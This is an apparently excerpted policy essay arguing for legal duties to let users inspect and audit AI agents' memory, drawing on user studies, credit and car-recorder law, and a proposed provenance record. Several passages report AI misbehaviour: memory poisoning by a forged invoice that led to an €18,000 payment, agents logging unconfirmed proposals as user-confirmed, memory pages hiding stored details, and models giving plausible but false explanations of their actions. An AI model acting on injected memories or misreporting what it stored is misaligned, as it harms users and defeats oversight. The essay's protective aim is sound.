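Many people don't know enough about an AI agent's memory to check it for errors. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, mostly about ChatGPT. Some thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation, and others that their chats retrained the model. One was unsure whether a memory function existed. Someone who believes that memory ends with the conversation has no reason to check for an error from last month.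 These interviews concerned older products, but *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding. Most of the 20 ChatGPT users interviewed were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them.

People do better when someone shows them the entries. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions about 18 regular ChatGPT users from their chat histories and linked each conclusion to the messages behind it. The participants reviewed 215 conclusions and, on average, felt more curiosity than distress. Most found at least one that made them uncomfortable, sometimes because it was wrong or distorted, and some wanted such errors corrected or removed. The conclusions came from the researchers' tool, not from ChatGPT's memory, and the researchers did not plant errors to test how many participants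 would catch. But the study does show that software can link a conclusion to its sources in a form ordinary users can judge.

Evidence on other privacy controls points the same way, though those controls were built to protect secrets, not to find errors. Of 211 British people who used AI assistants at least monthly, about half knew that they could delete their chat history, and 31% had done so. In 2021, researchers had 153 Google users look through My Activity, which lists what Google has recorded about them. The amount of detail surprised many of them, but afterwards they were less worried about Google collecting it, and only a quarter planned to change a setting or their behaviour. A memory page could likewise reassure users without leading them to correct anything.

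Showing users information inside the conversation may work better than putting it on a separate page. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants who had used a privacy panel built into a chatbot reported becoming more careful about what they typed. This is weak support for memory notices, because it relies on self-reports and concerns what people disclose rather than memory.

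### What a memory page can leave out

Even a user who checks an assistant's memory page may not see everything it remembers. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created two fictional people with 83 personal details each and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, in June and July 2026. They chose unusual details so that a correct answer would rarely be a lucky guess. They then compared the details listed on each product's memory page with those the assistant could give when asked directly about one at a time.

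ChatGPT's memory page listed 40% of the details, but direct questions revealed 71%. Claude's page and answers each covered 25%. Gemini and Copilot listed nothing from ordinary conversations, although direct questions revealed 30% for Gemini and 35% for Copilot. Across the five products, direct questions revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory pages. Asking "what do you remember about me?" also fell short, revealing 19 percentage points less than the direct questions.

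Google and Anthropic have both changed their memory pages since then, so the figures for Gemini and Claude are out of date. The gap also doesn't prove that a vendor keeps a hidden list, because an assistant might infer some details from entries the user can see. But it causes a problem for any law that requires vendors to show "all stored content", because a vendor could show its whole database and the user might still be unable to predict what the agent will act on. A regulator would have to test compliance from outside, as Jarin and colleagues did, by asking the agent questions and comparing its answers with the memory page.

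### Why a duty might be justified

The best argument for requiring inspection and audit is that the vendor holds nearly all the evidence and often decides whether to keep it. Users can't save a copy of a memory they have never seen, as they could with an invoice or email. European courts can order disclosure once a lawsuit has begun, but by then the old version of the memory may be gone.

The assistant also writes nearly all memories without being asked. Larger samples confirm this finding from 80 ChatGPT accounts. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a share of 95% of 7,051 memory updates, and Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports 99.4% of 12,112 memories from 766 users. Users can also cause storage by accident. Jarin and colleagues tested Copilot with fictional users, and when these users pasted in text that contained phrases such as "remember this",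 the share of details that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%.

Errors in memory also last, and they can look more certain over time. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two agents, HERMES and OpenJarvis, stored their own proposals when the user had never responded. Of the proposals they kept, the agents recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed. An agent could therefore record that a user had agreed to a supplier or a deadline when the user had only ignored a suggestion. Nobody can contest such a record without seeing it and knowing where it came from.

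Deleted information can still appear in an assistant's answers. After a complete deletion, ChatGPT still disclosed the correct detail in 27% of its answers to direct questions, and Copilot did so in 24%. Gemini disclosed none and Claude less than 1%, although both did worse after the pasted "remember" texts. A user who has deleted a false memory may reasonably think the problem is solved and stop checking.

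### Objections and replies

The evidence above supports the objection that few people will look at what an agent has stored about them. This weakens the case for a memory page as the main protection, but weakens the case for the other duties much less. Users receive a notice without having to look for it, and someone who has just lost €18,000 has a strong reason to check the agent's memory. A right that few people use can also help everyone else. Researchers know how ChatGPT writes memories largely because users exported and donated their data, including the more than 1,200 people whose exports Garimella used.

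Vendors can fairly object that these records hold sensitive data. Garimella found 703 memories, from more than a quarter of the users, that identified other people, such as children, former partners and colleagues. Two contained working credentials, and 23 contained medical details. Dash, Wu and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants in the study of 80 accounts. A history adds to the risk because it keeps what someone wanted to erase, and a partner who knows the password could read it.

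Vendors can reduce the conflict between preserving evidence and honoring deletion by keeping less text. A provenance record can store a pointer to the source document and a cryptographic fingerprint (a short code computed from the document) instead of a second copy. If the document turns up later, an examiner can recompute the code to check whether anyone has altered it. When a user deletes a memory, the vendor could erase the words and keep only the date and a note that the user deleted it. When the vendor's own software deletes a memory, the vendor should keep the text for a fixed period, because the user never asked for the deletion. A user who erases a false memory in anger may still destroy the best evidence, so the product should offer to save a copy first.

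A different objection is that some memory has no readable form. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, studied memory stored as keys and values, the arrays of numbers that a model computes from text it has read. Nobody can read "allergic to nuts" in such a memory. But Ramesh's system recorded which numbers came from which exchange, and could exclude an exchange on request. A vendor could therefore show users which exchange a memory came from, even when it couldn't display the content.

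Rollback is less certain with this kind of memory. A deleted exchange may already have influenced other entries, and a test could still tell the edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange. The method also worked best on a model of one particular size. The agents whose memories caused trouble in the three cases store text, as most current products do, so this objection concerns future designs more than present ones. If an agent makes payments and its vendor chose a memory that nobody can inspect, it seems fair for the vendor to bear the consequences when nobody can establish what went wrong.

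Cost depends on how much the law requires. A short record for each memory is far smaller than the complete operation logs that Deng and colleagues used. The users in Garimella's sample had about 16 memories each. If every memory had ten versions and each record took two kilobytes, the total would be 320 kilobytes per user, less than a typical phone photo. Engineering time and staff to answer requests would cost much more than storage, and would burden small vendors most. A law could limit the burden by applying the stricter duties only to agents that can make payments, delete files or act on health information.

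Vendors also worry that disclosure will help attackers, for example by revealing which texts pass a filter. Users don't need the filter's rules, only their own memories and where those memories came from. An examiner may need the rules, but can read them under a duty of confidentiality, as experts in lawsuits do. Hiding stored memories from honest users would do little to prevent attacks, because an attacker can open an account, feed documents to the agent and see what it stores. The objection is stronger against publishing examiners' full reports, so the published versions should leave out working attacks.

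Too many notices would defeat their purpose, but vendors could keep the number low. In Garimella's sample, about 65% of memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. If the vendor had sent notices only about the rest, the average user would have received five or six in total. An agent that reads invoices every day would produce more. This rule would also probably have produced no notice about the backup note in case 2, which was no more sensitive than the 65%.

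### How a right can become an excuse

A right to inspect an agent's memory could leave users worse off. If the law requires vendors to give users a page showing what the agent remembers, a vendor can argue that an injured user should have checked it. Vendors already use language that supports this argument. Columbia Journalism Review counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory.

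The page could also create evidence that the user was at fault, which can reduce compensation. If the vendor's log records that the bookkeeper opened the page a week after the forged number arrived, the vendor will argue that the firm saw the number and accepted it.

The studies provide good grounds for rejecting a claim that the user was at fault for not checking stored memories. Most participants who were trying to manage a memory didn't find the page, and the page may not have shown the entry. In case 3, the user would have had to notice that a line was missing. Courts might decide on their own that failing to browse stored memories is not fault, but a statute could establish this so that injured people don't have to argue it. The statute could also provide that a contract cannot turn the right to inspect memories into a duty.

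If a notice is specific and clearly explains a change, a firm that approves the change without checking it should share the loss, since vendors would otherwise gain little by writing such notices. The vendor should have to prove that it sent the notice, what the notice contained, and that the user had time to respond.

Xu and colleagues also tested a design that requires less of users. People chose in advance which of 15 categories, such as health or finances, the assistant should keep out of memory. Twelve of the 15 participants found its behaviour easier to understand than the ordinary version's, although their mental effort did not fall measurably. Such rules are better at preventing unwanted memories than false ones. A user who excluded all health information would also exclude any allergies, which Xu and colleagues give as an example of something people may want to exempt.

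### Credit files

Americans have had a legal right to learn what is in their credit files since 1970, when Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. They can now get free copies from the three national credit bureaus and dispute errors. A bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it can't verify.

In 2012, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about one in five consumers got a copy of their credit file each year. That is low for a document that can determine whether someone gets a mortgage, and people will probably check agents' memories even less often. Checking can uncover real errors, though. In a Federal Trade Commission study, researchers helped 1,001 people review their credit files. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and 5% had corrections that raised their credit score enough that they might get cheaper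 loans. Because the participants had help, these figures don't show how many errors people find alone.

Disputes have worked less well. In 2015, the Commission followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, and nearly 70% still believed that some of the disputed information was wrong. A right to dispute a record does little if the company checks the record against the same source that supplied the error. An agent's vendor could make this mistake by having the model check its own notes.

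The most useful part of the credit law is the notice it requires. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so, name the bureau and explain that they can get a free copy. The consumer learns about the file when it has harmed them, and knows where to get it. An agent could similarly show the memory it is about to rely on before it takes a serious action.

The law also requires bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, whether or not the consumer has checked them. Without a comparable duty, a memory law would leave users to check for errors themselves. A 2021 US Supreme Court ruling could limit users' ability to enforce that duty. TransUnion had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court let 1,853 of them sue for damages because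 TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses, but excluded 6,332 others whose false files had stayed in the company's database. A suit over a false memory that an agent hasn't acted on might fail in federal court for the same reason.

### Recorders in cars

When a crash triggers a car's airbags, its event recorder saves data for investigators, such as speed and braking in the last seconds before the crash. An American rule of 2006 left installation voluntary, but carmakers that installed recorders had to capture a minimum set of data and make a tool for reading it commercially available. By the 2017 model year, more than 99% of new cars and light trucks had a recorder. The European Union made recorders compulsory for new models in 2022 and for all new cars in 2024.

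The recorders have given investigators evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty and can favour either side. After many Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves, American investigators read 58 recorders, and 35 of them showed that the driver had not braked. A memory log could likewise clear a vendor, for example by showing that a user had typed the false account number. Careful vendors therefore stand to gain from a common standard.

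A 2015 American law treats the data in a car's event data recorder as belonging to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to access it. European rules restrict the data to accident research and analysis by authorities and exclude the owner's identity. These limits protect privacy but make the recorder less useful to an injured person. The American approach fits AI agents better because the user needs the record to make a claim.

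A few seconds of data can explain many car crashes, but an agent may make a false payment because of a forged number that entered its memory three weeks earlier. A recorder that started only when something went wrong would miss that entry. A memory recorder therefore has to run all the time, which raises the privacy problem that car recorders avoid by saving so little.

### A minimal provenance record

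Researchers have begun to work out what such a record should contain. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. It finds that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or repairing it, and calls rollback the rarest capability. It proposes six questions about every stored item: what permits it to influence an action (authority), which users and tasks may use it (scope), whether anyone can revise it (mutability), where it came from and what changed on the way (provenance), whether someone can undo it and its effects (recoverability), and whether it is evidence, a preference or a commitment to act (actionability).

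*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends also recording how long a memory is valid, whether it conflicts with other memories and how it influences later steps. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effect. The table combines these ideas in a short record for case 1, using invented details. It assumes that the firm had entered the supplier's real account number earlier.

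| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Supplier's account number, ending 4471 |
| Provenance | Invoice attached to an email from a new address; stored 3 March, 09:14; fingerprint of the file; versions of the model and memory software |
| Conflict | Replaces the number ending 9038, which the firm typed in on 12 January |
| Authority | Outside document; no confirmation by the firm |
| Scope | This firm's dealings with this supplier |
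| Mutability | The agent may overwrite it without asking |
| Actionability | Used as a payment detail |
| Recoverability | Old number kept until 3 September; one later summary also contains the new number |
| Use | Retrieved 24 March, 10:02; €18,000 paid; no question put to the firm |

An examiner could understand most of the dispute from three of these lines, which show that the number came from an unknown sender, that it replaced one the firm had supplied, and that the agent paid without asking. The recoverability line shows that deleting the entry won't be enough, because a summary also contains it. The same record could have prevented the payment if the software had checked the authority line first, as in the rule that Motwani tested.

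The software has to write this record, and the agent must not be able to change it. Xu and colleagues make the same point, because a model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what happened. Yao's proposed log of user interactions would miss some entries, such as those a background process writes. Liu and Zhao found that even a record made by software can cite the wrong passage for many memories, so the examiner needs access to the source as well as the reference.

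In case 2, the source would be the consumer's own message, and an examiner could see that it described a plan. In case 3, the record has to be kept after the memory it describes is gone. A single line stating that an update removed the allergy on a certain date, with the old text kept for six months, would give the user proof they would otherwise lack. Six months is the minimum the AI Act sets for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, but European claimants have three years to sue, so a complaint should stop the deletion until the parties have settled the dispute.
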